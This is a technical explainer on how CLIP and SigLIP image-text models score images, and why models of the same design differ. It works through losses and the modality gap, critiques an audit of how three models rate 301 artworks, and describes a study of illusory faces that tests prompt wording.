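# Why Vision Models Built to the Same Design Perceive Images Differently, and How to Attribute the Differences to Data or Objective

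## How image-text models are built and how they judge an image

An image-text model is a pair of neural networks that together score how well an image matches a piece of text. The best-known family descends from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Developers train each of these foundation models once, on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images, and then reuse it for many tasks. Other organisations have since rebuilt CLIP on different image collections, and some also changed the training method. The resulting models have similar designs and can score within a point of each other on a standard test, yet they may differ on what a particular image shows. Boisnard (2026), in *Ethology of Latent Spaces*, ran 301 artworks through three of these models and found that they differed on which works were dark, showed a human body or were political.

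In 2026 these networks are mostly used as parts of other systems. Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion contain one (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*). Google's Gemma 3, a language model that accepts pictures, also uses one. Dataset builders use CLIP to decide which web images to keep, and art historians have begun to sort collections with it. A quirk in one model can therefore affect the work of people who had no part in training it.

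### From a picture and a caption to one number

An encoder is a network that turns its input into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for texts. Both produce vectors of the same length, typically 512 or 768 numbers, so software can compare an image with a text directly.

The image encoder is usually a vision transformer, or ViT. *Cross the Gap* (Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. The encoder cuts the picture into non-overlapping square patches, converts each patch into a vector, and adds one extra vector to collect information about the whole picture. A stack of layers then mixes information among the vectors, and a final step projects the extra vector into the space shared with texts. ViT-L/14 is a "Large" vision transformer with patches 14 pixels on a side, so it cuts a 224 by 224 pixel picture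 into 16 × 16 = 256 patches. For text, a tokenizer splits the caption into words and word fragments, called tokens, and the text encoder turns the sequence into a single vector.

To score a match, the software takes the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1. Once both vectors have length one, it is simply their dot product, $x\cdot y$.

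In CLIP, a good caption typically scores nearer 0.3 than 1, because image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, a phenomenon known as the modality gap. Scores also vary between models. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports figures from DataComp, a project that scored 12.8 billion web images against their captions. The cutoff for the best-matching 30 per cent was 0.281 with one OpenAI CLIP model and 0.243 with a larger one. A cosine of 0.26 would therefore be in the top 30 per cent with the larger model but not with the smaller one, so raw scores from different models should not be compared directly.

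### Zero-shot classification

To classify an image with CLIP, a user writes a text for each candidate label, embeds the texts and the image, and picks the label whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. The user chooses the labels because CLIP was not trained to sort images into a fixed list of categories. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled examples and does no further training.

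Suppose a model compares a painted portrait with three texts and gets these invented but realistic cosines: 0.24 for "a painting of a person", 0.21 for "a painting of a building" and 0.19 for "a painting of a landscape". To turn them into probabilities, the model multiplies each cosine by a scale factor *t* and applies the softmax, which exponentiates each scaled score and divides it by the sum of the three exponentials. With *t* = 100, the scaled scores are 24, 21 and 19, and the probabilities are 94.7, 4.7 and 0.6 per cent. With *t* = 10, the same cosines give 42.6, 31.6 and 25.8 per cent. "A painting of a person" ranks first in both cases, but the apparent confidence comes largely from the scale factor. At *t* = 100, a lead of only 0.03 in cosine is enough to give it a probability of about 95 per cent.

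The probabilities also depend on which labels the user offers. Adding a fourth text, "a portrait of an old man", with a cosine of 0.25, lowers the probability of "a painting of a person" from 94.7 to 26.5 per cent, although neither the picture nor that label has changed. The wording of the labels also affects the result, so *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) follows the usual practice of writing several phrasings for each class and averaging their embeddings before comparing them with the image.

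### Two losses

Training adjusts both encoders to minimize a number called the loss, and the function that computes it is the model's objective. Each step takes a batch of *N* captioned images and computes the cosine of every image with every caption, which gives an *N*-by-*N* grid. The *N* cells on the diagonal hold the true pairs, called positives. The other *N*² − *N* cells pair an image with another image's caption and count as negatives. This is an approximation, because if a batch contains two photographs of the same breed of dog, the caption of one may also describe the other but still counts as wrong for it.

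CLIP's original loss, from Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, applies the softmax along each row and each column of the grid:

$$L_{\text{softmax}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

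Here $x_i$ is the embedding of image *i* and $y_j$ the embedding of caption *j*, both of length one. The first fraction is the probability the softmax gives to the right caption among all those in the batch, and the second is the probability it gives to the right image. The loss is small when every true pair scores higher than the mismatched pairs that share its image or its caption. With OpenAI's batch size of 32,768, the model has to pick the right caption for each image out of 32,768.

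The factor *t* is the scale factor from the worked example. The higher *t* is, the more it magnifies small differences between cosines. Training adjusts *t* along with the encoders, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100. Many papers call *t* the temperature, while others divide the cosine by a temperature τ, which makes *t* equal to 1/τ. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) uses the more accurate term "inverse temperature".

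The second loss comes from SigLIP, a Google model that Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, introduced. It treats each cell of the grid as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$L_{\text{sigmoid}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}\left(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b\right)}}$$

The label $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatched one. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−s), turns any score *s* into a probability between 0 and 1, here the probability that this image and this caption belong together. The new symbol *b* is a bias, a single learned number added to every score. (The formula as printed by Zhai and colleagues subtracts *b*, but their code adds it, and so does the code in Hugging Face's *Model card for ViT-L-16-SigLIP-384*.)

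The bias is there because mismatches far outnumber matches. In a batch of 32,768, only one pair in 32,768 is a match. If training started with cosines near zero and no bias, every pair would get a probability of about one half, and each image's mismatches would contribute about 22,700 to the loss, against 0.7 from its one true caption. The first updates would do little except push images and captions apart. Zhai and colleagues start *b* at −10 and *t* at 10, which gives a pair with zero cosine a probability of about 1 in 22,000, close to the true rate. In a small test, accuracy on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 object categories, was 63 per cent with this bias and 62 per cent without one.

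If the sigmoid model scores the portrait with a *t* of 100 and, for illustration, a *b* of −22, the three labels get 88, 27 and 5 per cent. These add up to 120 because the model scores each label independently. Adding a fourth label, "a portrait of an old man", therefore doesn't change the first three scores. Both formulas rank the labels for a single picture in the same order as their cosines, which the scale and bias can't change, but the training that produced the cosines differs.

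Bangachev and colleagues derived the exact conditions under which each loss can be driven to zero. The sigmoid loss needs a single threshold that separates every true pair from every mismatched pair in the dataset. The softmax loss, in the one-sided form they analyse, only needs a threshold for each row. A small example shows that the difference remains even when the softmax loss is computed in both directions. Three images score 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20 with their true captions, the first image scores 0.25 with the second image's caption, and every other mismatch scores 0.10. Each true pair beats everything else in its row and column, so increasing *t* takes the softmax loss to zero. No single threshold works, because the mismatch at 0.25 scores higher than the true pair at 0.20, so the sigmoid loss stays above zero until the encoders change. In principle, sigmoid training therefore pushes towards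 scores that are comparable across images. A released SigLIP model tested on ImageNet came close to the single-threshold condition but did not fully meet it.

SigLIP is contrastive, though it is often described otherwise. Its sigmoid loss draws matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart, which is what "contrastive" ordinarily means, as Lee, Chang and Sohn (2024) explain in *Analysis of Using Sigmoid Loss for Contrastive Learning*. Without the mismatched pairs, the encoders could satisfy the loss by sending every picture and caption to the same vector. The loss is also an objective rather than an architecture, and it can be used with exactly the encoders that CLIP uses. Boisnard is therefore wrong on both counts to describe SigLIP as having "a pairwise learning architecture rather than a contrastive one". Mistretta and colleagues do call the loss contrastive, but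 they wrongly add that it neglects the other samples in the batch, when the double sum in its formula covers every pairing of image and caption. "Pairwise" properly means that the term for one pair does not depend on the scores of the others. Under CLIP's softmax loss, how strongly a wrong caption is pushed away from an image depends on how its score compares with those of the other captions in the batch, whereas under the sigmoid it depends on that pair's own score. This independence also saves memory, because the chips never need to hold the full grid of scores at once, and Zhai and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss has an accuracy advantage that shrinks as batches grow.

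### What "the same design" leaves open

Two encoders, a shared space, a contrastive loss and captioned images from the web: that much is common to the whole family, and it leaves a great deal undecided. The training data alone can vary in source, size, filtering and language. The sets that come up most often are these:

- WIT (WebImageText) is OpenAI's unreleased collection of 400 million pairs, gathered with 500,000 search queries.
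- LAION-5B is a public set of 5.85 billion pairs from Common Crawl, an archive of the web, which the non-profit LAION filtered with an earlier CLIP model; LAION-2B is its English part.
- WebLI is Google's private collection, with text in more than 100 languages.
- DataComp is a benchmark for filtering methods built on a raw pool of 12.8 billion pairs, from which its organisers also released a filtered set, DataComp-1B.
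- MetaCLIP is an attempt to reproduce WIT by reconstructing its list of queries.
- DFN (data filtering network) names sets in which a neural network decides which pairs to keep.

Boisnard's three models are a convenient test case because between them they differ in almost everything a developer can choose. The table draws on the papers already named, LAION's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-L/14* and Hugging Face's *SigLIP (large-sized model)*. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the number of examples seen includes repeats.

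| | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | SigLIP Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | WIT (private) | LAION-2B (public) | English part of WebLI (private) |
| Pairs | 400 million | 2.32 billion | Undisclosed for the English part |
| Filtering | Text matches one of 500,000 queries; further criteria undisclosed | Cosine of at least 0.28 in an OpenAI CLIP model | Undisclosed in the SigLIP paper |
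| Caption language | English | English | English |
| Loss | Softmax | Softmax | Sigmoid |
| Parameters, both encoders | About 428 million | 428 million | About 652 million |
| Patch size | 14 pixels | 14 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Resolution | 224 pixels (a 336 version exists) | 224 pixels | 256 or 384 pixels |
| Tokenizer | 49,152 tokens | Same as OpenAI CLIP | 32,000 tokens |
| Batch size | 32,768 | About 79,000, later 86,000 | About 32,000 |
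| Examples seen | About 12.8 billion | 32 billion | 40 billion, plus 5 billion for the 384 version |

The two models in the left-hand columns share a loss, a network and a tokenizer, but differ in data, batch size and training length. SigLIP differs from both in almost every respect. It divides a 256 × 256 pixel image into 256 patches, the same number the other two get from a 224 × 224 image, so it uses about 30 per cent more pixels. The "Large" label also covers text encoders of different sizes. The weights file for Google's *siglip-large-patch16-256* is 2.61 gigabytes, or roughly 652 million parameters at the usual four bytes each. Hugging Face's *Model card for vit_large_patch16_siglip_256.webli* lists 316 million for the image encoder, which leaves about 336 million for text. If CLIP's image encoder is of similar size, as the shared label suggests, SigLIP's text encoder is about three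 times as large as CLIP's.

The documentation for these models also needs checking. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, wrote the card for SigLIP Large itself, and the card lists the training compute as 16 chips for three days. Zhai and colleagues report that figure for a smaller model that started from an already trained image encoder. The size of WebLI is also unclear. Cherti and colleagues put it at 29 billion pairs, whereas Bangachev and colleagues give about 10 billion for the data behind SigLIP 2, the successor model.

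### Recognition profiles

Benchmarks usually summarise a model's performance as one average. In tests by Cherti and colleagues, the OpenAI and OpenCLIP models in the table were effectively tied on ImageNet, at 75.5 and 75.2 per cent. The same tests included a search task on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions, in which the model must place the right picture among its top five results for a given caption. OpenAI's model did so for 61.1 per cent of captions and OpenCLIP's for 71.1 per cent.

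Equal averages can hide differences within a single test, too. Suppose two models each label 90 of 100 pictures correctly. They may fail on the same ten, or one may fail on ten night scenes and the other on ten drawings. A recognition profile is this pattern: what a model recognises, misses and confuses over a set of images, as opposed to its average score. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) offers a way to measure how far two profiles overlap, called error consistency:

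$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. If each model is right on 90 of 100 pictures, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. κ is then 1 if they fail on the same ten pictures, 0.44 if they share five failures, and about −0.11 if they share none. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) reports an average κ of 0.32 between human observers.

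*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) used this measure to compare image classifiers of an older type than CLIP, and found a suggestive result about data. Two quite different networks, both trained on ImageNet, agreed more in their errors than two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a version of ImageNet with the textures of paintings.

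Error consistency measures whether two models fail on the same pictures, but not what kinds of pictures those are. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) uses pictures labelled with what makes them unusual, such as odd texture, darkness or a partly hidden object. It divides a model's error rate on each group by its overall error rate. A model that errs on 25 per cent of all pictures and 50 per cent of dark ones has a ratio of 2 for darkness. CLIP models had lower ratios than conventionally trained classifiers for darkness, texture and shape, among others. But CLIP's overall accuracy was 18 points lower in that comparison, so it could have a lower ratio for darkness and still get more dark pictures wrong.

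Both measures count errors, so they require a correct answer. A question such as whether a painting is political may not have one, in which case we can compare only how the models' answers are distributed and where the models disagree.

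## Audits of released models: 301 artworks, illusory faces, and what the test itself contributes

An audit of released models runs the same images through several models, as their developers released them, and compares the outputs. The comparison is possible even for questions that may have no agreed answer, such as whether a painting is political. Boisnard's study of artworks is one such audit, and it reports very large differences between models. Some of those differences concern the artworks, while others come from the way the test turns cosines into yes-or-no answers.

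### Three models and 301 artworks

The artworks date from the fifteenth to the twentieth century. Most are Western, but the set includes fifteen photographs of African masks. Boisnard ran all the artworks through the OpenAI, OpenCLIP and SigLIP models compared in the previous section.

For each question, Boisnard wrote two opposed text descriptions, such as "apolitical neutral" and "political engaged". An image's axis score is its cosine similarity to the second text minus its cosine similarity to the first. In OpenAI's model, one of the masks has a cosine of 0.124 with "political engaged" and 0.152 with "apolitical neutral", so its score is −0.028. A work counts as political if its score is above zero. The table gives the share of works that score above zero on each axis.

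| Axis | OpenAI CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apolitical → political | 33.3% | 4% | 59.4% |
| Building or landscape → human body or face | 59.7% | 52.1% | 6.9% |
| Aesthetic → colonial | 69.6% | 81.8% | 9.2% |
| Institution → subversion | 74.9% | 72.3% | 85.8% |
| Ideal body → violence and trauma | 87.8% | 59.7% | Not stated |
| Darkness → brightness | 97.7% | Not stated | 77.2% |
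| Order → domination | 23–30% | 23–30% | 23–30% |

(The percentages fit 303 works, the number printed on one of the figures, better than 301. For example, 180 works out of 303 make 59.4 per cent, and no whole number out of 301 does.)

The colonial axis shows the widest gap, 72.6 percentage points between SigLIP and OpenCLIP. The three shares roughly agree only on the last axis, and even there the models' scores for individual works differ. Vermeer's *The Music Lesson* scores toward domination in SigLIP (+0.026) but toward order in OpenAI's model (−0.066) and OpenCLIP (−0.083).

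Boisnard also lists the works at the ends of several axes. The two works that SigLIP scores as most political are African masks, at +0.052 and +0.050, whereas OpenAI's model gives all fifteen masks negative scores. Four of the ten works that OpenAI's model scores as brightest are neon pieces by the conceptual artist Joseph Kosuth, photographed against black. Few of their pixels are bright, but Boisnard suggests that the word "neon" in training captions led the model to associate these images with light. The three works that OpenCLIP scores as darkest are by Ludwig Meidner, a painter of apocalyptic scenes, and Boisnard thinks that model does not separate a gloomy mood from a lack of light.

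Boisnard uses two terms for such results. "Algorithmic sensitivity" is the pattern of visual and semantic properties that most affect a model's scores, which Boisnard attributes to training data, architecture and optimisation together. "Emergent bias" is an unintended tendency that does not follow directly from the statistics of a model's training data. Boisnard distinguishes it from statistical bias, a measurable departure from a reference distribution, and from normative bias, a departure from an ethical or political standard. There is no reference distribution or standard for how political a Vermeer is, so only a comparison between models can reveal this sort of bias. A weakness of the definition is that a difference between models shows that at least one of them has some tendency, but not whether the tendency comes from the data. Other methods are needed to test that. Boisnard also interprets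 the differences as signs of each model's "culture", which needs a separate argument.

Boisnard acknowledges several limits. Boisnard chose the artworks, which may favour the hypothesis, and the set is too small to support firm generalisation. The axes overlap by an unmeasured amount. The wording of texts such as "colonialism, domination, exoticism, exploitation, otherness" reflects Boisnard's own critical assumptions. Most important, the comparison can't separate the causes of the models' differences. The three models differ in data, training and, in SigLIP's case, loss and network size, and Boisnard accepts that only access to the private datasets or controlled experiments could show how much each factor contributes. Even so, Boisnard regularly explains scores by what the training captions probably contained. For instance, Boisnard writes that SigLIP's low share of bodies "most likely"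 comes from the way WebLI captions describe modern paintings, though nobody outside Google can check those captions.

### What a share above zero measures

A problem that the paper does not discuss affects every percentage in the table. Let *x* be the embedding of an artwork, *p* the embedding of "political engaged" and *q* that of "apolitical neutral", all of length one. Let *m* be the average embedding of all the artworks. The axis score then splits into two parts:

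$$s(x)=x\cdot p-x\cdot q=\underbrace{m\cdot(p-q)}_{\text{same for every artwork}}+\underbrace{(x-m)\cdot(p-q)}_{\text{varies, and averages to zero}}$$

The first part is a constant that raises or lowers all the scores together, so only the second part distinguishes one artwork from another. An artwork scores above zero when its second part is greater than the negative of the constant, so the share of artworks above zero depends on the constant as much as on the artworks.

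Some of the constant may be genuine, since the average image in a collection of protest posters would lie closer to "political engaged". But the constant also depends on where the two texts lie relative to images in general, which is why the modality gap matters. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, measured the gap in several CLIP and SigLIP encoders, including SigLIP Large. A single direction accounted for 94.4 to 99.9 per cent of the squared distance between the average image and the average text. Texts differ slightly in their position along this direction. If "political engaged" lies a little closer to the images' side than "apolitical neutral", that adds to its score for every picture, whatever the picture shows.

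Sharma and Saxena also found that, in ordinary classification, the constant can change many individual answers without much effect on a benchmark average. They subtracted from every image embedding the images' average position along the gap direction, which is exactly equivalent to adding a fixed bonus or penalty to each label. Across three encoders and five sets of labelled images, 27 per cent of predictions changed, but accuracy fell only from 60.7 to 58.7 per cent, because the change corrected 5.8 per cent of the images and made 7.8 per cent wrong. Accuracy rose by about 2.5 points when they instead subtracted the full average from both images and texts and rescaled the vectors.

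Subtracting one cosine from another removes part of the problem. *Hide and Seek* (2026) models a text embedding as the average text embedding plus a concept-specific part. Both ends of an axis contain the average text embedding, so it cancels in the difference. The average image embedding remains, because the same image appears in both cosines.

Researchers still disagree about why the gap exists. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews the main explanations. One is that randomly initialised encoders already place their outputs in narrow, separate cones, and training fails to bring them together. Another is that the separated arrangement is a local minimum of the contrastive loss, since moving images and texts towards each other raises the loss. Bangachev and colleagues prove that a flat boundary through the origin must separate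 all the images from nearly all the texts if every true pair has a positive cosine, every mismatched pair has a negative one, and there are at least two more pairs than embedding dimensions. They found such a boundary, with no errors, in eight released SigLIP models.

The gap appears to have little to do with how well an image matches a text. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) analyzed CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP models with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each embedding into a small number of reusable features. Features that were active only for images or only for texts accounted for the whole gap, and removing them closed it without hurting the models' performance.

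### How a small shift changes the headline

Suppose that scores on the political axis follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.014, the average spread that Boisnard reports for SigLIP across all axes. If the mean is +0.0033, 59.4 per cent of the works score above zero. If the mean is −0.0245, only 4 per cent do. Subtracting about 0.028 from every score would therefore turn SigLIP's headline figure into OpenCLIP's, and subtracting 0.009 would give OpenAI's 33.3 per cent. Neither shift would change how the works rank from most to least political.

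The example shows what a shift can do, but it doesn't show that the three models differ only by a shift. Boisnard lists each model's ten highest and ten lowest scores on the political axis, which allows a rough check. In a normal sample of 303, the tenth value from either end lies about 1.86 standard deviations from the mean, so the tenth-highest and tenth-lowest scores are enough to estimate the centre and spread of each model's scores.

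| Political axis | OpenAI CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | +0.027 | +0.019 | +0.052 |
| Tenth highest | +0.014 | +0.001 | +0.040 |
| Tenth lowest | −0.023 | −0.102 | −0.031 |
| Lowest score | −0.032 | −0.146 | −0.039 |
| Estimated centre | −0.005 | −0.050 | +0.005 |
| Estimated standard deviation | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| Share above zero implied by these estimates | 31.9% | 3.5% | 59.5% |
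| Share reported | 33.3% | 4% | 59.4% |

The centre and spread of each model's scores are enough to reproduce all three published shares to within about one and a half percentage points. The shares therefore depend on how far the centre lies from zero relative to the spread. OpenCLIP's share is 4 per cent because almost its entire range of scores lies below zero. OpenCLIP may still distinguish political works from others, since its scores on this axis are more widely spread than those of either other model.

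The same thing happens on the brightness axis, where OpenAI's scores run from −0.018 to +0.129, so nearly every work counts as bright. Subtracting each model's average score first would put about half the works above zero in every model, and the shares would then carry hardly any information. To learn whether a model leans towards "political" in general, an auditor needs a zero point from outside the set, such as the average score of a large collection of unrelated photographs.

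### Why a small spread does not show coherence

The standard deviation of the scores, averaged over all axes, was 0.014 for SigLIP, 0.024 for OpenAI's model and 0.044 for OpenCLIP. Boisnard therefore calls SigLIP the most coherent of the three and OpenCLIP the most unstable, and classifies their ways of seeing as "semiotic" for SigLIP, "institutional" for OpenAI's model and "entropic" for OpenCLIP.

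But this standard deviation measures how much scores vary from one artwork to another, so a wide spread can equally mean that a model separates the works clearly. A model that gave every artwork the same score would have a standard deviation of zero and would be useless. A test of instability would need to check whether a work's scores change across different wordings of the same question or different photographs of the work. The ordering of the models also isn't consistent across axes. On the political axis, SigLIP's spread is about twice that of OpenAI's model, by the estimates above.

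The spread of the cosines also depends on the loss, for reasons unconnected with images. The loss multiplies each cosine by a learned scale factor *t*, so a difference of 0.01 at *t* = 100 has the same effect as a difference of 0.02 at *t* = 50. Two models can therefore make equally sharp distinctions with cosines on different scales. SigLIP's bias also compensates for a shift in all the cosines. Bangachev and colleagues tested SigLIP Large on ImageNet and found an average cosine of only 0.10 for matching pairs and −0.04 for mismatched pairs, whereas a good caption in CLIP typically scores nearer 0.3.

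Lee and colleagues provide a simple case in which the effect can be calculated. They studied the ideal arrangement of *N* image-text pairs when the embeddings have at least *N* dimensions. Each vector has a part that identifies the pair and a part, of relative size δ, that is the same for all images and points the opposite way for all texts. This second part is a modality gap. The difference between the cosine of a true pair and that of a mismatched pair is

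$$\frac{N}{(N-1)(1+\delta^2)}$$

With many pairs, this spread is about 1 when δ = 0 and about 0.1 when δ = 3, yet every image still has its highest cosine with its own text. Under the sigmoid loss, the best δ is zero when *t* is high enough and can grow without limit when *t* is low enough. Under the softmax loss, the best δ is zero for any *t*. Real models have far more pairs than dimensions, so the formula doesn't predict SigLIP's actual spread. But it does show that the loss alone can make two models differ tenfold in spread even when they rank everything identically.

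OpenAI's model and OpenCLIP both use the softmax loss, so the loss can't explain why one model's scores are spread nearly twice as widely as the other's. The cause must be some other difference in training, or the way each model happens to embed Boisnard's particular texts. Neither would justify the paper's description of OpenCLIP's associations as "stochastic".

### Which findings would survive a better measure

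Two measures avoid these problems. A rank correlation compares the order in which two models place the works. Spearman's version is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of works and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of work *i*, assuming no ties. It equals 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves it unchanged. The other measure is the standardised score, which subtracts the model's average and divides by its standard deviation. It tells us how unusual a work is by that model's own measure. Boisnard has published the raw scores, so anyone can compute both.

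The opposite placement of the African masks in OpenAI's model and SigLIP probably remains after allowing for a constant shift in scores. In OpenAI's model, the fifteen masks have an average score of −0.015, about one standard deviation below the estimated centre, and the highest-scoring mask is only about 0.3 standard deviations above the centre. In SigLIP, four masks are among the ten most political works, at roughly 1.9 to 2.5 standard deviations above the centre. Whichever four masks these are, OpenAI's model places them far lower relative to the other artworks, which a constant shift could not produce. The paper doesn't print SigLIP's scores for the other eleven masks, so the size of the reversal for the whole group is unknown.

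The finding about Kosuth's neon works also holds up. They make up four of the ten works that OpenAI's model ranks brightest, and no work identified as Kosuth's appears in the other two models' top tens. The disagreement over *The Music Lesson* probably holds up too. SigLIP places the painting with the minority of works on the side of domination, while the other two models place it with the majority on the side of order.

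Other findings are no longer supported. The 59.4 and 4 per cent on the political axis are not evidence that one model "politicises" art more than another. SigLIP's 6.9 per cent on the body axis doesn't mean that it recognises a human body in only that share of the works, since a portrait scores below zero whenever its cosine with "building-landscape" is even slightly higher. Boisnard argues that SigLIP makes the distorted bodies of Egon Schiele and Francis Bacon "invisible" because they are missing from its ten highest scores, while realistic nudes are present. Shifting the scores would not change the top ten, but 293 works are missing from it, and a fair test would compare the average ranks of realistic and distorted bodies.

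The paper's own tables contradict Boisnard's claim that SigLIP is more attentive to actual light and dark. Boisnard bases the claim on SigLIP placing masters of strong shadow, such as Rembrandt, among the darkest works. Two of its three darkest images are Rembrandt self-portraits, though the file names suggest they are copies of the same one, and its third-brightest work is Rembrandt's *Anatomy Lesson*. Brightness is also the only axis that can be checked independently, because software can measure lightness directly from the pixels. Boisnard mentions a standard method for doing so but doesn't report how well each model's ranking agrees with it.

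Artistic style offers another check, since museums record it. Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, tested nine OpenAI CLIP models on works from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. Given texts of the form "an artwork in Baroque style", the best model ranked the recorded style first for 45.7 per cent of works. It did far better at matching paintings to short descriptions, ranking the right one first among about 1,500 in 81.4 per cent of cases. Many of the style errors were between neighbouring movements, such as Impressionism and Post-Impressionism, and some margins were tiny. In one example, "Academic" beat the correct "Post-Impressionist" by 0.171 to 0.167. Many of the political scores in OpenAI's model are about as small as that margin. Asperti and colleagues warn that using an image's similarity to texts to test what a model has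 picked up from it can mislead, particularly with art, where much of the content isn't verbal.

Standardising does not remove the effect of wording, because a different pair of texts defines a different direction, *p* − *q*, and may rank the works differently. *SAGE* (2025), a method for making zero-shot classification less dependent on misleading cues such as backgrounds, uses this effect by trying many phrasings for each image and keeping those that separate the candidate labels most clearly. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) repeats its experiments with a second set of phrasings and reports that its conclusions hold under both. An audit of artworks could similarly use, say, ten versions of each pair and keep only the differences in rank that appear under most of them. Boisnard acknowledges that other wordings would probably give other results, but counts this as support for the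 thesis that closeness in the embedding space is not a stable measure of meaning. It may well support that thesis, but it also weakens every specific claim about what a particular model associates with politics, because such a claim might hold for only one choice of words.

### Illusory faces and the wording of the question

Another 2026 audit, *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026), studied pareidolia, the experience of seeing a face in an object such as an electrical outlet. It tested the effect of wording and added a control that the artwork study lacks, images with the illusory face removed. The photographs, 4,536 in all, came from FacesInThings, an existing collection in which annotators had marked each illusory face and recorded what kind of being it resembled. The main analysis covers the 3,408 faces that annotators saw as an animal, a cartoon, an alien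 or something else not human.

The researchers gave each model the marked region and five categories: human, animal, cartoon, alien and other. Two of the six models were OpenAI CLIP models, the small ViT-B/32 and the ViT-L/14 that Boisnard also used. Three were generative models, which take an image and a question and write an answer: LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM. The last was an image classifier with no text encoder, which assigned each region to the category whose annotated examples it most resembled.

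For 400 of the photographs, the team also made three controls. One was a background crop from the same photograph. Another was the marked region cut into an 8-by-8 grid with its tiles shuffled, which keeps colours and local texture but destroys the arrangement of eyes and mouth. The third was a blank patch in the region's average colour. If a model answers "human" because of the face-like arrangement, it should do so less often on all three controls than on the region itself. Chen and colleagues call this difference in rates pareidolic selectivity.

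They also varied the category descriptions. One version gave only the category names. A second described each category as a kind of face, such as "a human face" or "an animal face", with "none of the above" for "other". A third widened "human" to include human-like face patterns and, for the generative models, added that the crop might contain one. For CLIP, a further version averaged four texts per category and described "other" by concrete content, such as "household objects without a face". The table gives the percentage of images labelled human.

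| Model and description | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled tiles | Average colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, names only | 11.0 | 16.8 | 5.8 | 12.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, kinds of face | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, face-like patterns | 96.2 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2-VL, kinds of face | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100 |
| SmolVLM, kinds of face | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Image classifier, no text | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
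| CLIP ViT-B/32, kinds of face | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, four texts | 36.2 | 29.8 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, kinds of face | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, four texts | 35.5 | 19.5 | 19.8 | 0.0 |

When the categories are described as kinds of face, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have similar rates on the regions themselves, 59 and 51 per cent, but the controls show that they are doing different things. LLaVA-1.5's rate falls as the face disappears, reaching zero on blank patches, while Qwen2-VL labels every blank patch human. When asked to describe twenty of these patches, Qwen2-VL described a person each time, and it gave the same description when the researchers supplied no image. Its answer to a blank patch therefore comes from what it learned about language rather than from the picture.

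The models' selectivity for intact regions depended on how the categories were described. LLaVA-1.5 lost its selectivity when the description mentioned face-like patterns, labelling nearly everything human, including blank patches. With one text per category, both CLIP models labelled shuffled tiles human far more often than intact regions, and the smaller model labelled 86 per cent of shuffled tiles human but only 71 per cent of photographs of real people. With four texts per category, both CLIP models became selective, labelling the intact regions human more often than any of the three controls.

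This happens because zero-shot classification makes CLIP pick the text with the highest cosine, however poor the match, and hardly any image resembles the phrase "none of the above". With that wording, the smaller CLIP model labelled only 0.5 per cent of shuffled regions "other" across all the photographs. When "other" described actual objects and textures, the model gave that label to 62 per cent of the shuffled regions and 98 per cent of the blank patches. The phrase "not a face" worked no better than "none of the above", and with it the model labelled 86 per cent of blank patches "human". So the model was partly choosing "human" by default, much as a constant offset can put an artwork on one side of an axis before its content has any effect.

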